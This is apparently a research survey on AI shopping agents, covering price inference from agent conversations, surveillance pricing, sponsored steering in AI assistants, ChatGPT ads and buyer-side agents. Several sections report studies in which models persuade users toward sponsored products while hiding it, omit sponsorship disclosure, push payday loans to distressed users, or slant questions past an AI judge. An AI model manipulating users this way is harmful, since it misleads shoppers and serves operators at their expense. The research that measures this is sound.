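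The seller agent had instructions to answer honestly and not to push expensive models or bring up the budget. Afterwards, a separate AI model read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It could not see the instructions or the price list, but it could see any prices mentioned in the conversation.

The table shows its average estimates, including those from two follow-up tests on the profiles.

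| Assigned limit | Profile | Profile, with personal details cut from the transcript | Profile written without any words about money | Secret dollar budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

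The slope is how many dollars the estimate rises for each one-dollar rise in the assigned limit. It was 1.00 with profiles and 0.21 with secret budgets. In the secret-budget case, the estimates stayed between $111 and $222 while the true budgets ranged from $50 to $500.

An agent given a buyer's profile shops the way that person would, which leaks information about what the buyer will pay. Alavi and Nozari call this "role coherence". The student's agent asked whether moving from a $50 model to a $90 one made sense, while the audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and did not object to a price of $399.99. An agent given only a budget had no character to act out, so it asked much the same general questions whatever the amount.

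The estimates were often inaccurate despite the slope of 1.00. Only 58% came within 25% of the assigned limit, and the average estimate was too high at all six levels. A shop that charged the average estimate would have lost most of its customers, though it could correct for this after watching who bought. Alavi and Nozari did not set any prices from the estimates.

No real person held these limits either. The $500 is what two researchers thought a serious audiophile would pay, and the model that read the conversations broadly agreed, but actual audiophiles differ. When the researchers wrote three profiles all meant to suggest a limit of $300, the average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. The experiment shows that a conversation reveals what kind of customer the agent is shopping for, which is valuable to a seller but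 less precise than knowing the customer's own limit.

The study also used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for every role. This may have made the student easy to identify, because the estimating model and the buyer agent shared assumptions about how students shop. Alavi and Nozari argue from theories of role-play in language models that other models would behave the same way, but they did not test any. On the other hand, a less scrupulous seller agent might get more information than this one did by asking leading questions or trying several prices.

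### Why telling the agent to keep quiet is not enough

A seller can build a profile of a buyer from the questions the buyer's agent asks and how it reacts to each price, even if the agent has been told not to reveal anything about its user's finances. That instruction can keep the agent from stating a number, but the agent still needs to ask questions and respond to prices to find suitable headphones. To hide a tight budget completely, it would have to treat a $40 difference as trivial, and then it might well buy the wrong pair.

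When a copy of the model deleted every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcript but kept the discussion of products and prices, the slope fell only to 0.93. Alavi and Nozari conclude that the signal comes from how the buyer shops rather than from personal details about the buyer.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the seller agent had heard the personal details before they were deleted. In the printed example, the buyer mentions being a graduate student and the seller responds by recommending its two cheapest models, which stayed in the edited transcript. A seller that never learned about the degree might have offered other products and left fewer clues. Prices also mattered a good deal. When the researchers deleted the dollar amounts instead, the estimates still ranked the six profiles correctly but were far too high, reaching $1,390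 for the audiophile.

The researchers also never told an agent with a profile to be discreet. The agents with secret budgets therefore differed from the others in both the information they held and the instruction to hide it, and that instruction may explain some of the gap between 0.21 and 1.00. An agent might also hide part of the signal by bluffing, as a trained buyer in the bargaining studies did about its budget. Whether a shopping agent could keep bluffing throughout a conversation about features is an open question that would be easy to test.

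### Hiding the shopper, and who benefits

Alavi and Nozari propose three defences but have not tested them. Each makes the shopping less personal.

An intermediary could turn a buyer's profile into a generic request before the seller's side sees it. "A graduate student who studies in the library for eight hours at a time" might become "wireless headphones, long battery life". The seller then learns less about the student's budget, but also doesn't learn that the headphones have to stay comfortable for eight hours.

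The agent could instead present a different persona in each session, so that sellers can't reliably infer who the user is from any single conversation. But the persona affects which products the agent asks about. If a student's agent poses as a consultant, the student will hear about noise cancellation for long flights, and sellers may also charge the student what they would charge a consultant.

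With pooling, a service would send many shoppers' requests through one channel so that no seller could link a conversation to a person. This would prevent a shop from building a file on someone over the years, but shoppers would lose recommendations based on past purchases. It wouldn't obviously stop sellers from inferring what a buyer will pay as they did in the experiment, where each estimate came from a single conversation with an unnamed buyer. A seller could still read the conversation and choose a price before it ended.

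These defences would help some shoppers more than others. When the seller knows little, its estimates move towards the middle, as they did with the secret budgets. That protects a buyer who would pay $500 but looks like someone who would pay $222, but it doesn't help a buyer with $50 who looks like someone with $111. Removing the words about money from the student's profile also raised the estimate, from $88 to $142. If shops used such estimates to set prices, students on tight budgets would often want the seller to know it, and better-off shoppers would have the most reason to hide their circumstances. Sellers might soon treat an agent's concealment as a sign that its user has money.

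### The tools on sale

Shops were estimating what customers would pay long before they had chatbots. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies involved in what it calls surveillance pricing to describe their products. The staff's initial findings (FTC, 2025) draw on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together these companies had at least 250 clients, from grocery chains to online casinos.

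Some of the tools set prices for a whole group of stores. Others build a profile of each customer from their location, purchases and behaviour on a website, including mouse movements and how much of a video they watched. The client can use the profile to choose which discounts to offer the customer or which products to list first. The staff give the example of a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula. A retailer could infer that the shopper is a parent in a hurry who cares less about price. It could also show new parents its more expensive baby thermometers first. A pharmacy could withhold a special offer from its regular customers because they would probably buy anyway.

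The companies told clients to expect revenue growth of 2–5%, and some claimed that profit margins would rise by 1–4%. The staff did not check these sales claims. The examples are hypothetical, and Nordqvist says this was to protect confidential business information. Some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices.

The commission voted 3 to 2 to release the findings, according to the FTC. Ferguson (2025), one of the two opponents, complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the majority had rushed them out after a couple of months of receiving documents. The findings are good evidence that retailers can buy such tools, but they don't measure what any shopper paid.

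### Five prices for a dozen eggs

Two shoppers can also see different prices for reasons unrelated to who they are. PBS's *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* explains that dynamic pricing can raise a price when demand is high. The price then depends on when someone shops. In a random price test, a company shows different prices to people picked by chance and counts how many buy at each price. Only personalised pricing depends on data about the buyer. A single shopper can't distinguish a random test from personalised pricing, because that requires comparing the prices shown to many shoppers at once.

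*Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, compares the prices that different shoppers saw on Instacart, a large American grocery delivery service. In September 2025, Groundwork worked with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union to have volunteers fill online baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop at the same time. They repeated this for five shops. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 supplied complete enough data to analyse.

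About three quarters of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and basket totals differed by about 7%. Some shoppers saw the same sale price next to different "original" prices, so a $3.99 box of crackers looked like a bigger bargain to some than to others.

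Everyone shopped at the same time, so dynamic pricing can't explain the price differences. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not predict who saw higher prices. This is consistent with Instacart's account that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. The test was too small to rule out minor differences between groups, and the researchers recorded past use of Instacart only for the Target shops, but they found no evidence that Instacart charged people according to what they could afford.

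Groundwork Collaborative also estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of a year's grocery spending, so it compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart ran short tests and assigned prices at random, as it said, few families would get the highest or lowest prices all year.

Instacart's price tests were still meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). After two weeks of criticism from customers and politicians, Instacart announced that it was ending all price tests on individual items, and that families ordering the same goods from the same shop at the same time would now see the same prices.

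Shops and food brands may still test promotions on Instacart's users, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had earlier told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide who gets an offer. A discount that only some customers receive amounts to a higher price for the rest, like the pharmacy's offer that leaves out its regulars. Rules that cover only the listed price would miss such discounts, which matters because regulators are moving towards requiring disclosure. The FTC now favours that step, according to Consumer Reports' *Is That Price Personalized?*.

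### What happened when a company tried it

The best field evidence on personalised prices comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to receive suitable applicants. The buyers were small businesses, not households. In 2015, the company let Dubé and Misra show 7,867 new employers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. The usual price of $99 was far less than the company could profitably charge, since doubling it to $199 reduced sales by only a quarter.

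Dubé and Misra then used machine learning to relate each employer's response to the answers on its registration form, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits offered. They used the results to calculate the most profitable prices. Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Predicted revenue per employer who saw it |
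|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |

Raising the price for everyone from $99 to $327 increased revenue by 55%, and personalising prices added a further 19%. A ban on personalised pricing would not have prevented the larger increase.

The predictions held up in a second experiment on new employers, a test that few pricing studies include. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249 and some a personalised price of up to $499. Revenue per employer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 at the personalised prices. Personalised pricing therefore earned 10% more than the $249 price, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The company settled on $249 for everyone.

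Whether employers would have gained from personalised prices depends on the price used for comparison. Against a single price of $327, 63% of them would have paid less with uncapped personalised prices. But the others would have lost so much that employers' total gain would have fallen by a quarter, a loss bigger than the rise in the company's revenue. The $499 cap would have reduced the loss to 2%. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter actually adopted, the capped prices would have reduced employers' total gain by 11%. Nobody would have gained compared with the old $99, since no personalised price was lower than that. Dubé and Misra use $327 as their main benchmark because a maturing company would eventually have found that it was charging too little. That is reasonable, but many of the employers who gain by this comparison would have paid two or three times the price of a few months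 earlier.

Small companies hiring part-time staff did best, while larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits did worst. Dubé and Misra show that if the buyers who gain least are given enough extra weight, personalised pricing is better than the $327 price, even though buyers gain less in total. Someone who cares mainly about Cleo can therefore approve of prices that someone who adds up all the gains would reject.

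Limiting the data the company could use did not reliably help employers. Dubé and Misra calculated the effect of letting the company use different combinations of six types of information. Employers as a group did worse under every combination than under the single price, and some combinations with less data hurt them more than using all the data. With cruder groups, the company sometimes put employers who would pay little together with those who would pay a lot, and charged them all too much.

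Nordqvist reports a similar pattern in groceries, citing an October 2026 working paper by Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano. They used the 2018 purchases of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at one American supermarket to simulate personalised prices in 24 product categories. Profits rose by 7.1% and 84.1% of the shoppers were better off, but shoppers as a group were worse off, so the average loser must have lost more than five times what the average winner gained. The supermarket never charged these prices, and the simulation leaves out rival shops, where customers facing a large surcharge could have gone instead.

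A seller can learn much more from an agent that discusses a shopper's needs and reacts to each price in turn than from a registration form or a loyalty card. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that Netflix could have raised its profits by only 0.8% by tailoring prices to demographic data alone, and such small returns may be why personalised prices have been rare. Owens and Law (2026), both of Groundwork Collaborative, argue in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that assistants such as Walmart's Sparky collect large amounts of data on shoppers and so help to entrench surveillance pricing online, though they give no example of a retailer that has set a price based on a chat.

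## Shopping assistants that serve the seller or the platform

A company that runs a shopping assistant can profit from what it knows without changing any price, by steering shoppers towards products that benefit the company or a sponsor. The company knows its catalogue and which sellers pay it for a sale. The shopper usually knows neither, so they can't tell whether the assistant recommended a product because it suits them or because it earns the company a commission.

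### What a commission does to advice

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two vacuum cleaners, A and B. B costs $30 more. Depending on the shopper's home, it is worth anything from $50 less to $50 more than A, with every value in between equally likely. Buying B instead of A leaves the shopper between $80 worse off and $20 better off. The shopper can't work out the exact figure, but the assistant can by asking about carpets and pets. An honest assistant recommends B only to the 20% of shoppers who gain from it.

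Now the maker of B starts paying the assistant's operator a commission. Suppose the operator values a dollar of the shopper's gain as much as a dollar of its own, perhaps because disappointed customers leave. With a $10 commission, the assistant will recommend B unless B would leave the shopper more than $10 worse off than A would. The table shows the effect of larger commissions, with all gains measured against buying A every time.

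| Commission on B | How often the assistant recommends B | Average gain from B when recommended | Average gain of a shopper who always follows the advice | Average gain of a shopper who knows the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | $10 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $10 | 30% | $5 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $20 | 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | 60% | −$10 | −$6.00 | $0 |

A shopper who knows about a $10 commission should trust the advice less but still follow it, because B is the better buy on average when the assistant recommends it. If the commission is above $20, the shopper should ignore the assistant and buy A. This avoids a loss, but the shopper also misses out on B in the homes where B is better.

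Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the further an adviser's interests lie from the listener's, the vaguer the advice has to be for the listener to believe it. Past a certain point, the advice carries no information. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani applied similar reasoning to financial brokers in 2012. They found that commissions can help wary customers by giving the broker a reason to find out which product suits them. But when customers believe the advice is neutral, sellers can exploit them through high prices and high commissions. In theory, disclosing the commission protects trusting customers by making them wary.

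### Two thousand readers choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested both the steering and the remedy on 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of its search results as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

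| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

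Choosing at random would give the sponsored books a 20% share. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, but the sponsored books' share more than doubled when the models were told to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly. Only 22% of the people facing open persuasion and 15% of those facing hidden persuasion noticed any bias, though those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly. Hiding the intent reduced the sponsors' sales by a third, so a seller who wants to avoid detection has to accept weaker persuasion.

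The models rarely lied, so a rule against false claims would miss nearly all of what they did to promote sponsored books. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they were much more likely to attach caveats to the rivals or describe them flatly. These last two tactics were more closely linked to shoppers choosing the sponsored book than any other tactic, including praise for it. The models chose their tactics to fit each conversation, so the link may not be causal. The listings in *Toolflation* misled buyers by raising expectations of one product, but a shopping assistant can get the same result by lowering expectations of its rivals.

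Shoppers chose sponsored products 5.7 percentage points less often with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect may be larger, because with groups of about 400 people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. The comparison was also not strictly randomised, because Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled version in February, as separate studies. But the labels clearly did not bring sponsored choices back close to 20%.

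One likely reason is that a label identifies the sponsored product but doesn't show how the sponsorship has influenced the descriptions of the other four. The models used the same tactics with or without labels, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The readers also had little reason to resist, since the book was free and sponsored books were no worse on average.

### Whether the readers lost anything

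Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of the book they had chosen, to see whether they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers conclude that the models had truly convinced people, because those who had merely given in would have taken the dollar.

That finding is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. Because sponsorship was random, a sponsored book matched the reader's request about as well as the other books the search returned. Readers who followed the model lost only the chance to choose for themselves among similar books, which may not be worth much to someone who knows only the descriptions. In real markets, sellers decide whether to pay for sponsorship, some because their product suits the shopper well and others because it has a high margin or sells badly without help.

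The $1 offer also measured what readers expected from a book they hadn't opened. Persuasion works by raising expectations, so someone led to expect too much would turn down the dollar. The offer also couldn't detect a drop in value from $6 to $3, since both are above $1. Most participants took the dollar even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so many probably didn't care much which book they got.

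The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. This is a closer test of exploitation, which depends on what people would have refused if they had known. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. It fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and a negligible 1.2 with search. Some people may have given up a book they would have enjoyed because they resented the manipulation. Others may have wanted a different book, which was not on offer. The test therefore shows at most modest harm to readers. The harm to other sellers is much clearer, since under open persuasion the unsponsored books made up four fifths of the total but received only 39% of the choices.

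### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

Steering does more damage when the sponsored product costs more. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel assistants and recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much. The operator's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsors.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who did not (49%). When a user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, most models usually mentioned the sponsored one, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. As in the book experiment, the models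 chose what to mention without inventing facts, and Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers.

The researchers also varied the commission between 1%, 10% and 20% of the ticket price. Unlike in the vacuum cleaner example, the size of the commission had little consistent effect on most models' recommendations, which depended more on how the ticket would affect the user's finances. The models' bias seems to come from a general tendency to do what the operator wants, so an operator could get them to steer users without telling them what each sale is worth. Many models recommended the expensive flight less often when instructed to consider only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time.

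*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero. Asking for a table is an easy and useful defence, but it worked because the model had access to both flights. If a real assistant never retrieves the cheaper flight, the table won't include it.

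A table also doesn't help when the whole category is bad for the user. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the operator instructed the model to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models brought up payday loans in all 200 trials. This count came from a keyword search, so it could include replies that warned against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested this was rare.

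### Steering by choosing the question

An assistant can also influence the buyer's choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, scored from 0 to 10 on three features. The first feature, unnamed in the example, is called sound quality here.

| | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
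|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Suppose the maker of B is the sponsor. The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. A and B have the same battery life, so the question can only help B. One shopper cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and least about battery life. Another cares mostly about comfort. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and a recommender that knows only this answer picks B for both. On Li's scale of how well a product serves the shopper, the sound lover gets 0.525 from B and would have got 0.760 from A, even though nobody lied and the recommendation was sensible given the answer.

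Li then tested how often this would happen in 40 synthetic cases, using invented products and preferences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a program answered them honestly in place of real shoppers. A separate recommender had no information about which product had a sponsor.

The recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when the questions were neutral, and 70% of the time when GPT-6 Sol was told to ask about the sponsor's strength but not the rival's. That change left 12 of the 40 simulated shoppers worse off and none better off. But a milder instruction, that the platform would benefit from one product and that the model should remain helpful, changed no choices.

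In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mild encouragement was enough to influence most models. The model told about the sponsor also made the recommendation, whereas in Li's test it could only ask a question, and it nearly always asked a fair one. The newer model might also explain the difference. Withholding sponsorship information from the recommender may therefore remove much of the accidental bias, but it won't stop an operator who deliberately biases the questions.

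Such steering would be easy to miss. In 20 of the cases with slanted questions, an AI judge checked whether the recommendation fitted the conversation. It approved all 20, although five had left the shopper noticeably worse off. When the same judge assessed whether the question covered the real trade-off, it flagged all 20. An auditor should therefore examine an assistant's questions as well as its answers. Li does not claim that any shopping platform does this, and a test with one simple product template can't show how much such steering would affect real people.

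### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, as sponsored links below the chat, to people on the free version and the cheaper "Go" plan. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and presented advertising as a way to keep a free version available. A free version benefits people who would not pay for a subscription, and any harm from the ads has to be weighed against that benefit.

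*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the promises OpenAI made at launch. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. If several advertisers fit, the most relevant one comes first. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not the chats. By Battelle's summary, OpenAI also promised that ads would not affect the answers, but reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models".

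The system's design seems consistent with the promise about answers. ChatGPT's ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that an auction follows. An auction can take relevance into account, but it also lets money influence which ad appears.

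If this separation holds, ChatGPT's ads are more like the placement versions of the book experiment, where sponsorship had little effect, than the persuasion versions. But the product is changing quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the advertising rules between March and August. OpenAI also allows some ads for health and finance, where buyers find it especially hard to judge what they have bought.

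In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business. A shopper can move within one app from an assistant that promises neutral answers to a seller's agent. Because the shopper gets there by clicking on an ad, the closest comparison is the labelled version of the book experiment, in which more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

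Google also shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Maier and colleagues report that it extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Meta hopes to fund its assistant Muse from transaction fees. A retailer's own assistant has a conflict of interest even without ads or commissions, because the retailer earns more on some products than on others.

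### What outsiders can check

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) audited the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews in September 2026. The audit submitted 117 shopping questions written by real users, such as which phone to buy, three times each from the Netherlands. Among answers that named a product, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference ("my pick would be...") in 79%, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of these answers, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%.

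The assistants sounded confident, but their advice was inconsistent. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. For two lists of five products, that would mean one or two in common. The overlap was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but ChatGPT still seems to change its "pick" a good deal from one request to the next.

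The audit did not test whether payments influence the recommendations, which would be difficult because the picks vary so much by chance. A sponsor's product in one answer is no evidence of bias, so an auditor would need many answers to the same question and a list of who pays. Tests through the developer interface may not help, because the public and developer versions of ChatGPT had only 12% of their cited websites in common. The experiments with flights show how models respond to an operator's instructions, but not what instructions any company gives, so users still largely have to trust the promise that ads don't affect answers.

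Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lurie and colleagues, which found that ads in ChatGPT were most likely to appear when users asked for product recommendations, showing up in 10–14% of those sessions.

Shops can't easily see an assistant's influence either. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. Among people who had not visited the store in the past week, visits to a product rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers in the day after an assistant named it. But 89% of the visits that followed a recommendation had no trace of the assistant, and over half came after a web search. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, so they have an interest in showing that such answers matter. Even by their figures, about 98 of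 every 100 answers led to no visit to the named product within a day.

### Evidence that general assistants don't push sales

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) argues that general assistants act for the buyer and are poor salespeople. It examines 279 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which a user seemed to be asking a GPT model what to buy. The model's first reply used a recommending phrase in 23% of them, but never a phrase that moves a sale forward, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In newer answers from GPT-5.4, these sales phrases appeared in about 10% of answers to prompts that mentioned buying or ordering, but in none of the answers to requests for a recommendation.

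Tannenbaum works for AISO Boost, a company commercially associated with Javo, an AI sales agent for businesses, so a finding that ChatGPT can't sell is good advertising for Javo. The paper discloses the connection and describes its limits, including that it counts exact phrases, which can't show whether an answer influenced the buyer.

That limit matters because the models in the book experiment steered readers by how they described the alternatives, which a search for "add to cart" would have missed. Most of the conversations also predate ads in ChatGPT. The 23% is hard to compare with the 79% in the September audit, because the audit covered newer models, counted only answers that named a product and did not rely on a fixed list of phrases.

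Still, Tannenbaum's main point fits the other evidence. The models in the book experiment described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way when they weren't told to persuade. General assistants seem to push a sponsor's products only when an operator asks them to, and then most of them do. Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5 nano, a small model, a sales role in five invented cases. It proposed a next step in all five, compared with two as a general assistant, but chose the right product no more often. It recommended a 24-month contract to a customer who might outgrow an office in six months.

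According to a Walmart figure cited by Owens and Law, shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. This comparison can't show how much Sparky increases spending, because shoppers decide for themselves whether to use it. Owens and Law nevertheless treat the figure as the minimum by which such agents will raise spending.

Tannenbaum cites an earlier randomised company study of Javo, an agent trained on 4.6 million sales conversations. The study covered 100 websites and 14.8 million visits. Visitors who engaged with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy than those who engaged with a leading general model that had the same tools. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. The company has an interest in these numbers, but random assignment makes the 10% a better guide to an agent's effect than Walmart's 35%. The extra sales could come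 from better matches between buyers and products or from pressure on buyers. The study also tracked returns, complaints and cancellations, which can reveal some bad matches, but a buyer who never learns that a better product was available has no reason to complain.

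## What a buyer's own agent can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy for steering is an agent that works only for the buyer. It could compare every shop, read the small print and haggle without tiring. Some economists expect such agents to remove much of the seller's advantage.

### The case for handing over the shopping

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market takes work. People have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Economists call the cost of this work transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 book chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents can do most of this work for very little money. Buyers should gain, because many sellers profit when buyers skip this work.

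Suppose many shops sell the same kettle at prices spread evenly between $50 and $100. The lowest price among n shops averages 50 + 50/(n + 1) dollars. If each check takes $2 worth of a shopper's time, the shopper should check four shops, since a fifth would lower the expected price by only $1.67. The kettle then costs $60 on average, plus $8 of time. An agent that can check a shop for one cent should check 70 of them, and the total falls from $68 to about $51.40. If most shoppers had such an agent, a shop charging $90 would sell very few kettles, so prices should fall too.

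Shahidi and colleagues expect similar gains elsewhere. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and an agent that knew their habits could pick a better one. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces people who sell homes every day, and an agent could draw on the experience of millions of sales. An agent can also be more patient than a person who wants the negotiation to end, since it can run many negotiations at once and start months early. That should help, since patient hagglers on eBay get better prices, but a seller's agent can be just as patient.

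Hidden quality is a harder problem for a buyer's agent. The chapter lists used cars, insurance and legal services as markets where agents could compare many sources and notice discrepancies. This works if the agent can read the facts somewhere, such as in a car's service record, but not if only the seller knows them.

Shahidi and colleagues also have doubts, because many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops and this largely failed to happen. Sellers may also respond to agents by making their prices more confusing. The chapter contains no experiment and leaves open how agents would affect buyers and sellers overall.

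Some of the best evidence for the optimistic view comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to ask each restaurant's agent about seating and prices. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its usual price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing.

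When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total gain customers could have achieved. With an ordinary keyword search they did less well, but they still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and doesn't know about the seating. So agents can fill an information gap by asking questions, at least when businesses answer honestly. The researchers tested dishonest businesses separately.

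### What a stronger agent is worth

If both sides send agents, the result may depend on whose agent is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, using their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in an office marketplace, and nobody could step in once trading began.

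Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. People actually exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price to a seller or a buyer. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

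The two effects nearly cancel out. By these estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents. Much of what someone gains from a stronger agent therefore comes at the other person's expense. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Extra deals can benefit both sides, though in a mixed market some may have been deals that Haiku users missed.

Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and either end meant unfair to one party. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. An average near 4 could result from complaints in both directions that cancel out, but satisfaction with the deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, a modest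 awareness of the difference could have gone undetected. But these participants saw all four results side by side, which gave them a better chance of noticing a difference than an ordinary shopper would have.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference to prices. Users therefore have little control over the result beyond choosing the model and explaining what they want, which can be difficult. Shahidi and colleagues note that a house seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Claude's interviews in Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

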